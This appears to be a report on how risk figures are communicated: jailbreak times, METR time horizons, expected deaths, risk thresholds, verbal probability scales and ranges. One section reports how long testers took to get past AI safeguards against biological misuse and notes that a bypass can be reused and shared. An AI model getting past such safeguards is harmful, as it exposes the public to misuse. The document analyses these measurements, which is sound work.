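A system with no incidents has no measured number of hours per incident, because dividing by zero gives no answer. It's tempting to report the length of the test instead, as in "more than 1,500 hours per incident". The rule of three gives a more careful limit. If a test of n hours has no incidents, the highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is about 3 in n:

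1. At a constant rate r, the chance of no incident in n hours is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.
2. Setting that chance to 5% gives rn = 3.00, to two decimal places.
3. The limit is therefore r = 3/n, or T = n/3.

If a system runs for 1,500 hours without an incident, the upper limit on its incident rate is one every 500 hours. A system with that rate would have a 5% chance of getting through the test without an incident. One that averages an incident every 1,500 hours would have a 37% chance, so an incident-free test is weak evidence even that the system averages at least 1,500 hours between incidents.

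The same rule applies to any unit of use. A self-driving fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no more than one per 100 million miles.

A single incident doesn't settle the question either. If one incident occurs in 1,500 hours, the 90% confidence interval runs from about one every 316 hours to one every 29,000. This range looks very lopsided in hours. It is easier to use as a rate, between 0.03 and 3.2 incidents per 1,000 hours, which shows that 1,000 hours of use could well bring several incidents.

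The rule holds only if the test resembles real use and the testers notice every incident. If their monitor misses half of the incidents, 1,500 hours without a recorded incident is compatible with an actual rate of one every 250 hours.

### Minutes, hours and the "40-fold improvement"

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published its first public report on trends in AI. In a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government announced that the time testers needed to get around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours. It called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement", after noting that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied across companies.

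In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers took 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours, about 42 times as long, to get past those of a system released six months later. Biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily, and the press release omits that the tests were limited to it. The institute found that other kinds of misuse were often much easier, and that some recent systems still had weak protection. It warns that progress can look rapid or slight depending on which systems and types of request people measure.

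Like the thirtyfold reduction in OpenAI's hacking tests, the multiple can change a lot with a small change in one measurement. If the first system had taken 20 minutes to defeat instead of 10, the improvement would have been 21-fold, even though the second system would be just as hard to defeat.

Hours are still the right unit for some questions. Seven hours of expert work is a meaningful obstacle for someone acting on impulse, and a longer attack may give a company more time to notice and close the account. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its testers, so the figure may understate how well the safeguards protect the public from unskilled attackers. A company deciding whether its new safeguards were worth building would also learn more from the two times, 10 minutes and 7 hours, than from a report that testers defeated both the old and new versions.

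The hours are much less useful to an official who wants to know how many incidents to expect, because that depends on how many people try and how long they persist. Suppose 1,000 people have the testers' skill, and the time needed to defeat the safeguards rises about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. If 900 of them would spend up to an hour and 100 would spend a week, the number who succeed falls tenfold, from 1,000 to 100. If all 1,000 would spend a week, it doesn't fall at all, and if none would spend more than an hour, it falls to zero.

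The relation T = 1/r also fails here because attackers don't have to repeat the full search for every harmful answer. The institute measured the time needed to find a bypass that worked across a range of requests. Someone who spends seven hours finding one can then ask many questions, and could share it with others who spend no time searching. A successful bypass is also not itself a harm, since the institute notes that its measure doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

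On balance, the evidence supports saying that the better-defended system took much longer to defeat, but not that the danger fell by a factor of 40. The press release would have been clearer if it had said, "In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one system and more than 7 hours to defeat another released six months later."

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, popularized another figure in hours, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found that the time horizon rose from less than 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling at least every eight months or so.

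The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a human would take to do the work, and the model may need only a few minutes. The figure is calculated from many separate tasks, each of which the model either completes or doesn't, rather than from timing the gaps between failures as a model runs. It is therefore easy to misread as "the model works for an hour before it fails".

If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of human work, a one-hour horizon at 50% success would mean an average of one failure per 1.44 hours of that work, not one per hour. The model would be reliable only on much shorter tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take a human 19 minutes, and would reach 99% only on tasks that take less than a minute. Real models may not follow this curve, so developers should measure the task lengths at which a model succeeds 80% or 99% of the time instead of deriving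 them from the 50% horizon.

The UK government's press release allowed this misreading. It reported that the length of some hacking tasks AI systems can complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months, but it didn't mention the 50% success rate or explain that length meant the time a human would need. A minister could reasonably have concluded that the systems completed such tasks reliably, or that they worked unsupervised for that long. The release did give a success rate for software engineering, where models completed hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time.

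The most serious confusion would be over whether a higher number is good or bad. More hours per incident means a safer system, but a longer time horizon for hacking means that a model can carry out longer attacks, while its failures are usually harmless. If an official saw both figures rise from one hour to ten on the same page, the first would show an improvement in safety and the second a growing danger.

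## Deaths, lives and comparisons with familiar dangers

Deaths offer a common unit for comparing risks as different as car crashes and pandemics. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. An accident with a 10% chance of killing 50 people has 5 expected deaths, even if it could never kill exactly 5.

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death for one person. In the 1978 seatbelt study, a single car trip in the United States carried a 1-in-3.5-million chance of death, or about 0.3 micromorts. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 11,000 micromorts. Micromorts are easy to convert to expected deaths, because if a million people each face one micromort, the expected number of deaths is one.

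Two of the studies below are about AI risks, one is about self-driving cars, and one is about existential risks, without naming specific ones. The rest are about refugees, diseases, wars and charity.

### When 8,000 deaths equal 8 billion

Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000, or 8,000, the same as if 8,000 people were certain to die.

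| Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 | 99.9999% |

If the victims are a random sample of the world's population, each person's risk is one micromort in every row. But the one-in-a-million event would kill everyone, while the certain loss would leave nearly everyone alive to mourn and rebuild.

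The argument for treating the three rows as equally bad has four premises:

1. Each death counts the same, whatever the cause and however many other people die.
2. A possible loss counts in proportion to its probability.
3. Someone can estimate both the probability and the death toll.
4. Deaths are a good enough measure of the harm.

It follows that a risk with more expected deaths is worse, and that an agency with a limited budget should prevent as many expected deaths as it can. Reasoning this way guards against an inconsistency in how people value lives. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) points out that people protect a life vigorously when it is the only one at risk, but value it less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy.

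Each premise is open to dispute. *Normative scales*, a summary of this research, contrasts the view that every life has equal value with the view that large losses are disproportionately serious because they threaten a community's survival. On the second view, the bottom row is the worst. An official might instead give priority to preventing the 8,000 certain deaths, because that is sure to help someone. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, so it can't settle this disagreement.

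The total also leaves out people who would have lived later. If extinction prevented the lives of just 100 billion future people and each counted as much as a person alive today, the expected loss would rise from 8,000 lives to 108,000. Including these people and leaving them out are both choices, and philosophers disagree about which is right.

Some harms involve few deaths or none. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes damage to fundamental rights or to public information as inherently difficult to quantify. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK, and found that participants worried much more about present AI risks, such as discrimination and misinformation, than about future catastrophes. A ranking by expected deaths would put many of those present concerns near the bottom.

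Finally, multiplying the probability by the death toll can make a guess look like a measurement. If forecasters think the chance of extinction lies between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths range from 800 to 800,000. A report that gives only "8,000 expected deaths" shows one point in that range. The death toll may be just as uncertain, and expert surveys use different tolls to define a "catastrophe". An author can avoid much of this problem by giving the probability, the toll and the range alongside the expected deaths.

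### How people respond to the number of lives

Estimates of expected deaths are of little use if readers don't respond to the number of lives. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students about sending a plane with water-purification equipment to refugee camps. The plane could keep about 1,500 people alive each day, whatever the size of the camp. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.5 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.5 for camps of 250,000. They chose to send the plane 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% when it was large. These figures exclude the 17% of students who thought the plane would save substantially more people in the small camps.

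Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this psychophysical numbing, and compare it to how an extra lamp is more noticeable in a dark room than in a bright one. In another experiment, they asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% required more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Among students who gave the same answer for every disease, the median was 100.

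Attempts to repeat this research have had mixed results. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) collected five samples totaling 4,799 people. With two of the samples, they repeated the plane experiment and found the same preference for small camps. With the other three, they repeated an experiment in which 54 students had favored saving 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000 over 4,500 in a camp of 250,000, and each time they found the opposite preference.

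The format may explain part of the difference. In the plane experiment, each page gave the share of a camp's need for clean water that the plane would help meet. That share rose from 5% to 50% in one small camp and from 5% to 7% in a large one. The figure of 1,500 lives appeared only in the introduction. In the experiment that failed to replicate, the programs promised to save 4,500 people. The percentages in the plane experiment may have drawn attention away from the lives. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways, including whether people judged each program alone or against another.

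Two other results suggest that format matters. When the students in the $10 million experiment later saw how many lives each treatment would save, only about 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion saved. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a study in which a war's perceived size grew with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32. By that formula, a war with nine times the deaths seems about twice as large. When people saw the same casualties expressed as deaths per day, the power was 0.99, so perceived size rose almost in proportion to the deaths.

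Numbing may occur because people judge a death toll against others they have encountered, according to research described by the British Academy. Most fatal events kill very few people, so people notice differences between small tolls but not between huge ones. If this is right, readers will have particular trouble distinguishing an AI disaster that kills 10 million people from one that kills 100 million, because they have almost nothing to compare either with.

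Descriptions of an AI safeguard should state how many lives it would save, because a reduction in expected deaths from 100,000 to 99,000 may sound trivial next to one from 2,000 to 1,000, although both would prevent 1,000 expected deaths.

### One victim or many

Tabi Ward tested a related idea on AI risks in a thesis project, described in the forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. 1,794 people in the United States, the UK and Australia each read one story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim, and the other half used statistics to describe the scope of the problem. All the stories made readers more concerned about AI, but those about one victim did so slightly more. The difference was 0.06 points, which is small on any common rating scale but statistically significant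 (p = 0.016).

The post is inconsistent about the reason. According to its text, readers found the stories about one victim more vivid, but according to a figure caption, they found them less vivid. The text and the caption also number the two kinds of story differently.

The caption is probably a mistake, because the published statistics fit the text better. In those results, using statistics instead of one victim in a story lowered concern by 0.04 points through the difference in vividness. This is what we would expect if statistical stories are less vivid and vividness raises concern. The caption could be right only if vivid stories made people less concerned, which is the opposite of the post's conclusion.

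Even so, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the two versions of each story contained different information. Greater concern also doesn't mean better judgment. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that described a hypothetical future instead of a reported event.

Research on charity gives conflicting evidence about whether describing individual victims increases donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed 2024 attempt to repeat a well-known donation experiment from 2007. But *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026) found that videos with photographs and stories of individuals in a humanitarian crisis raised more money than videos of data, and that videos combining the two raised the least. A charity might reasonably drop the statistics,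 but an official deciding how much to spend on AI safety still needs them.

### Dividing money among existential risks

Adding up expected deaths across extinction risks works poorly, because people can die only once. If two independent risks each have a 50% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected deaths from each are 4 billion. The expected deaths from both together are 6 billion, not 8 billion, because the chance that at least one occurs is 75%.

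Survival depends on avoiding every catastrophe, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two catastrophes, where the chances of survival are 4% and 40%, or 1.6% overall. Raising the first chance from 4% to 9% makes the overall chance 3.6%, while raising the second from 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%. The gain of 5 percentage points helps more than the gain of 40 because it is proportionally larger.

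Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three existential risks. Participants knew the chance of each disaster and how much the full budget would reduce it. They sensibly gave more money to risks that were easier to reduce, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

The wording of the problem made little difference. One group of 783 people read how much the money would reduce the chance of each disaster. A second group of 797 read how much it would increase the chance of avoiding each one. A third group of 492 also saw how many times larger the full budget would make the chance of avoidance, which is close to the number they needed. About 59% of those who started the third version failed a comprehension check, compared with about 34% in the others, and those who passed still made the same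 errors.

Elga and colleagues report no significant effect of wording, but one of their tests couldn't have found any because it compared average allocations, and three shares of a fixed budget always average one third. Another result suggests that the survival wording may have led people to allocate less well. The correlation between people's allocations and the best possible ones was 0.74 when they read about the chance of disaster, and 0.52 in both groups that read about survival.

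The error matters less when risks are small. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving one risk and a 90% chance of surviving another, adding one percentage point to the first raises overall survival by 0.9 points, and adding it to the second raises overall survival by 0.99 points. An official who puts every risk at a few percent can therefore add them up without much harm. For larger risks, Elga and colleagues suggest showing officials several complete budgets, each labeled with its effect on the total risk. They did not test this, and their participants were members of the public.

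### Lightning, flying and nuclear plants

Writers often compare an unfamiliar risk with one that readers know. Lightning kills roughly 20 to 30 people a year in the United States, which is less than 0.1 micromorts per person. If an AI system had a 1-in-12-million chance each year of killing everyone, its developer could truthfully say it was about as likely as lightning to kill a given American. But lightning kills a similar number of people each year, while the AI system would almost certainly kill nobody in a given year but could kill everyone at once. The lightning figure also comes from counted deaths, whereas the AI figure would be a judgment.

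The choice of comparison can make the same risk look small or large. Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, or about 120 micromorts per person. An AI risk of 100 micromorts a year is slightly lower than the risk from traffic and more than a thousand times the risk from lightning. A developer might prefer the traffic comparison and a campaigner the lightning one. Giving both would show readers the size of the risk without steering their reaction.

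Comparisons with flying often mislead because people overlook the denominator. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. An AI service with the same hourly rate of catastrophic failure would have about a 1% chance of such a failure each year if it ran for 10 million hours a year, and about a 63% chance if it ran for a billion, though the shared rate might make it sound as safe as an airliner. The failures might also do far more damage than a plane crash.

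A comparison between AI and nuclear plants depends on which events are compared. A plant's reactor core can be damaged without anyone dying, so a probability of core damage is not comparable with a probability of deaths from AI.

A comparison is most informative when the two risks have the same outcome, denominator and quality of evidence, and when the reader is choosing between them. A hospital deciding between an AI system and a doctor should compare their error rates on the same patients. A comparison becomes manipulative when an author uses it to imply consent, as in "people accept the risk of driving, so they should accept this one". Drivers choose to drive and benefit from the trip, but someone killed by another person's AI system may not have chosen the risk or benefited from it. Survey designers sometimes show forecasters familiar probabilities as reference points, which can influence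 their answers.

### How safe a self-driving car has to be

People may also demand more safety from a machine than from a person. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people about traffic risks of different sizes. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), residents of Tianjin, China, read a death rate for either human-driven or self-driving cars, given per kilometer driven or relative to population, and then chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

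The researchers used the answers to estimate how the share of people who accept a risk changes with its frequency. They concluded that people would accept self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* converts this into deaths, starting from a global rate of 17.4 per 100,000 and putting the acceptable rate at about three to five. The article gives the rate per 100,000 drivers, but the World Health Organization's figure of 17.4 is per 100,000 people.

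In an interview titled *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers cautioned that a single survey was not conclusive. Accepting a risk on a questionnaire is also different from riding in the car or voting to allow it.

A standard requiring self-driving cars to be four times as safe as human drivers would be hard to verify. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet could have no more than one per 400 million. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive about 1.2 billion miles without a fatal crash to show this with 95% confidence. Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the evidence does not yet show even that robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

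A low average death rate may not be enough for public acceptance. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that a fleet with fewer deaths per mile could still be unacceptable if it created "risk hot spots". For example, if a fleet halved total deaths but killed more children crossing the road, a count of expected deaths would show only the improvement.

### Numerical limits for AI

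Regulators in some industries set a limit in advance and compare each estimated risk with it. Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds. The table lists the examples they cite and adds a US benchmark for core damage, meaning severe overheating of a reactor's fuel.

| Industry | Limit | Event |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing |
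| US nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Core damage |
| UK nuclear power | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | Death of a member of the public |
| UK nuclear power | "Broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million per plant-year | Death of a member of the public |

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage, the chance of at least one such accident worldwide would be about 4% each year. The limit sounds much stricter when stated for one reactor than for the whole industry.

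Risk limits set for individuals don't transfer directly to AI catastrophe. British regulators chose theirs for people exposed to a nuclear plant, whose deaths would not end humanity. The "broadly acceptable" level is one micromort, or a one-in-a-million chance of death, per year. Applied to an AI system that could kill everyone, it would permit a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, or 8,000 expected deaths. The risk would reach the "unacceptable" level only at 800,000 expected deaths a year.

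For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cap the percentage points a system may add to the chance that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. They contrast such limits with the capability thresholds companies already use, which depend on what a model can do. Capabilities are easier to test, but a company can't tell whether its capability threshold is strict enough unless it knows how much harm it is willing to accept.

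They therefore recommend that companies first define an acceptable level of risk, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Companies could then explain their decisions in terms of harm without depending entirely on weak risk estimates.

Caputo and colleagues propose several tiers of risk, each with required safeguards, instead of a single limit. In their example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are acceptable, but chances of 95% and 5% are not. Because the tiers keep probability and severity separate, they preserve some of the information lost in a figure for expected deaths. They favor numbers for cyberattacks, where past incidents provide a baseline, and detailed scenarios for risks with very uncertain estimates, such as loss of control over AI.

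The history of nuclear power gives some support for starting with imperfect numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first systematic estimates of reactor risk in 1975 and partly rejected them in 1979. But the estimates had already drawn attention to small failures that regulators had neglected, and similar methods later became central to nuclear regulation. AI developers have less to work with than nuclear engineers, who could estimate failure rates for many of a reactor's parts.

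A limit for each company would also not cap the total risk. If ten companies each ran an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe every year, society would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. Caputo and colleagues note that companies currently set their own acceptable risk levels because regulators have not stepped in, and suggest surveying affected populations as one way to start choosing these levels. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists how to determine acceptable risk as an open problem.

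A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues warn. A company could bring its estimate under the limit by making its system safer or by changing an assumption in the calculation. With no past AI catastrophes to check the estimate against, an auditor would have to examine every assumption to find out which the company had done.

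## Words, risk levels and ranges

Instead of a single number such as 20%, risk reports often give a verbal probability such as "unlikely", a level such as "High", or a range such as 10% to 30%. Words and levels are easier to produce when there is little evidence, and a range shows readers how uncertain an estimate is. But readers may take a word or a level to mean a very different probability from the one the author intended.

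The experiments in this section concern military intelligence, climate change, floods, radon, lotteries and official statistics. None tested AI risks, so applying their findings to AI is an inference.

### What readers think "unlikely" means

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote in a report to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the report's author had expected readers to take "fair" to mean "not too good".

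Some organizations try to prevent such misunderstandings by giving each term an official range. The table compares the scales of NATO, the US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | Lowest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 10–40% | 60–90% | "Highly unlikely", below 10% |
| US intelligence | 20–45% | 55–80% | "Almost no chance", 1–5% |
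| IPCC | 0–33% | 66–100% | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% |

A 15% risk is "unlikely" on the NATO and IPCC scales, but US analysts would call it "very unlikely", their term for 5% to 20%.

Official ranges don't help much if readers ignore them. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States the NATO scale and then an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast said half of them were "likely" or "unlikely" to survive (or to die), gave the matching range instead, or gave both. Participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

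Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those given words alone chose a number in the official range, compared with 69% of those given numbers alone. Adding words to the numbers left the share at 69%.

With words alone, the typical answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". The forecast's phrase "half of these civilians" may have suggested that figure to readers. However, numbers still worked better than words when the researchers excluded everyone who had answered about 50%.

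In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), Mandel and Irwin also reanalyzed an earlier experiment that didn't have this problem. Its 924 participants read statements from real US intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probability each term could mean. On average, 51% of a reader's range fell inside the official one when readers had no scale to consult. A link to the scale raised this to 60%, and printing the numbers in brackets after each term raised it to 82%. A glossary at the back of an AI risk report would probably help a little, and numbers beside the words much more.

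Ho, Budescu and colleagues took another approach, basing the scale on how the public already uses the words. Chicago Policy Review's *Understanding Uncertainty* reports that consistency in interpretation rose by 63% in the UK and by 100% in Australia. Those are relative increases with no baseline, so they don't show how many readers understood the new terms.

### Why "unlikely" differs from "a small chance"

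Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead readers to different conclusions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared negative phrases such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. The IPCC recommends negative phrases for low probabilities.

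In one experiment with 481 UK residents, people put "unlikely" at 24% on average and "a small possibility" at 19%. The wording had much larger effects on their other answers:

| Response | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to a sea-level rise that no climate model had predicted | 60% | 11% |

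Juanchich and colleagues suggest that people often use "unlikely" in conversation to contradict someone who sounds too sure. Readers may therefore think a scientist is disputing a claim when the scientist meant only to report a low probability.

In another of the experiments, readers who saw a numerical range of 10–33% or the positive phrase believed that more scientists agreed with the projection than readers who saw "unlikely" did. Saying that temperatures were "likely" not to reach a given level didn't have this benefit.

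The effect on concern is less clear. The wording made no difference to concern in that experiment, but in a later one, people were more concerned about rising temperatures after reading the positive phrase. Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". If these findings carry over to AI, a developer who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may lead readers to think that the risk is low, and also that experts disagree or that the claim has little evidence behind it.

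Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested whether people value a gamble differently when its odds are given in words instead of numbers. They ran the study online with 200 people in the UK, though they call it a laboratory experiment. Participants picked one of ten lottery tickets that might pay £2, then named the lowest price they would sell it for. Fifty-one participants read the chance of winning as a number, and 149 read it as an IPCC phrase.

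People asked for 154 pence on average when the chance of winning was given as "75%" and 140 pence when a win was described as "likely". That 14 pence difference could be due to chance, but among people who took "likely" to mean roughly 75%, the difference was about 23 pence and statistically significant. Bodenberger and Thommes conclude that people dislike the vagueness of words even when they interpret the words as intended.

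This is weak evidence about AI risks. For a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, worth 2 pence on average, people in both groups asked for about 75 pence, so many had probably misunderstood the task. A 1% chance is also impossible to produce with ten tickets. Using words instead of numbers made no clear difference at chances of 1% and 25%, and most published estimates of AI risk are low. And the participants were valuing a possible gain, whereas officials have to judge a possible harm.

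### How much accuracy forecasts lose

Analysts also discard information when they write a word instead of a probability. One who gives an event a 62% chance and another who gives it 78% would both write "likely" under the US scale. This loss matters only if the difference reflects real knowledge.

Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 percentage forecasts about world politics that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each one to the midpoint of a wider category, as if the forecaster had used a word, and checked how much less accurate the forecasts became.

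They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, the difference is 0.4 and the score is 0.16. Lower scores are better. The table shows how much the score worsened on the median question, for all forecasters and for "superforecasters", the top 2% each year.

| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
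|---|---|---|
| Seven terms on the US intelligence scale | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three, such as low, medium and high | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two, such as likely and unlikely | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters lost the most accuracy because their forecasts were the most detailed. Their percentage losses also look large because their original errors were small. For forecasters as a whole, a good seven-term scale reduced accuracy only slightly. The greater danger with such a scale is probably that readers will misunderstand the terms.

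Forecasters in this study gave numbers, not words, and the rounding assumed an ideal reader who always picks the midpoint, so real readers would lose more information. But the forecasters answered on average 76 days before a question closed, so the results don't show that anyone can distinguish a 3% chance of catastrophe this century from a 5% chance.

The Brier score also understates how much rounding can matter when an event is rare but extremely harmful. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores almost exactly zero. The scores are nearly equal, although the first forecast implies a hundred times as many expected deaths.

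### "Critical", "low" and "very low"

AI companies describe their most serious risks with words and levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability. "High" means that a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could create unprecedented kinds of threat.

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of its "Critical" thresholds includes a fivefold speedup in AI progress. None of these numbers is a probability. A minister who learns that a model is "Critical" knows roughly how much harm OpenAI is worried about, but not how likely OpenAI thinks that harm is.

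The same word can also mean different things at different companies. Google DeepMind calls all of its main danger thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", whereas OpenAI uses "Critical" only for the higher of its two levels. Someone comparing the companies could wrongly conclude that a Google model that reaches one of these thresholds is as dangerous as a "Critical" OpenAI model.

Anthropic's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk as "low rather than very low" describes a risk instead of a capability. Readers can see that the company now considers the risk higher than "very low", but not whether it rose from 0.001% to 0.01% or from 1% to 5%. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, tie their term "broadly acceptable" to a number.

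Borrowing an existing verbal scale wouldn't solve this problem. NATO's lowest term, "highly unlikely", covers everything below 10%, so a 9% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance would get the same label. A scale for AI catastrophe would need several terms below 1%, perhaps each covering risks ten times smaller than the last, with the numbers printed beside them.

The advantage of risk levels is that a company can commit in advance to particular safeguards at each one. The drawback is that levels show a change in risk only when it crosses a boundary. On the NATO scale, a rise from 9% to 11% changes the term, while a rise from 11% to 39% doesn't.

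A number can also be better than a risk level at motivating people to act. Timmons and Lunn (2023), in *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon*, found that "1 in 5 homes" was more effective than "high risk" at encouraging people to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Governments and companies place each risk in a cell so that officials can compare many risks at a glance.

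One step on an axis usually represents a large jump. In the UK's National Risk Register, each level of likelihood is five times the one below it, from under 0.2% to over 25%. A one-level drop looks the same anywhere on this scale, but its size in percentage points varies. Moving a risk from level 4 to level 3 might cut its likelihood from 10% to 2%, a reduction of 8 points, while moving another from level 2 to level 1 might cut it from 0.5% to 0.1%, a reduction of only 0.4 points.

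Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested this problem in two experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, using imaginary floods. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 7.6 of 18 questions about comparing risks. Those who read a short paragraph with the same information averaged 7.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

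In the second experiment, some participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The second set of labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. It let people read some answers off the axis, but it still helped when the researchers excluded those questions. Even with these labels, people got more than 40% of the answers wrong.

Color can cause another error. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, found that people preferred to move a risk from one color to another, such as from red to yellow. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. The group advises against using color when a matrix is meant to inform rather than persuade.

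OpenAI's Astra card grades misbehavior from 0 to 4. The grades only rank severity, but a reader might assume that level 4 is twice as bad as level 2. A manager might also favor a safeguard that moves a model just below the "High" risk level over one that reduces the risk more without changing the level.

### Do ranges reduce trust?

A range can show that a precise-looking figure is uncertain. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, the 0.063% rate of serious flags has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04% to 0.09% if the tasks are independent. The 0.4% rate of attempts on outside targets is based on only two attempts, so its interval is much wider, from about 0.05% to 1.4%. Both intervals account only for chance variation, not for missed incidents or differences between the test and real use.

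Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. The topics included global warming and immigration. Some people read only an estimate, while others also read a numerical range or a statement that the figure was uncertain.

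People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes a modest loss of confidence in the number as appropriate, since the number is uncertain.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, which surveyed 10,519 people in several countries about COVID-19 statistics. Numerical ranges slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source. Vague statements that a figure was uncertain could damage trust in both, although the results varied between countries. An AI developer should therefore write "0.4%, with a range of 0.05% to 1.4%" instead of "about 0.4%, though this is uncertain".

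Readers may still draw the wrong conclusion from a wide range. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, found that people perceive wide predictions as less certain. In one sense a wide prediction is more certain, because warming is more likely to fall between 1 and 5 degrees than between 2 and 3.

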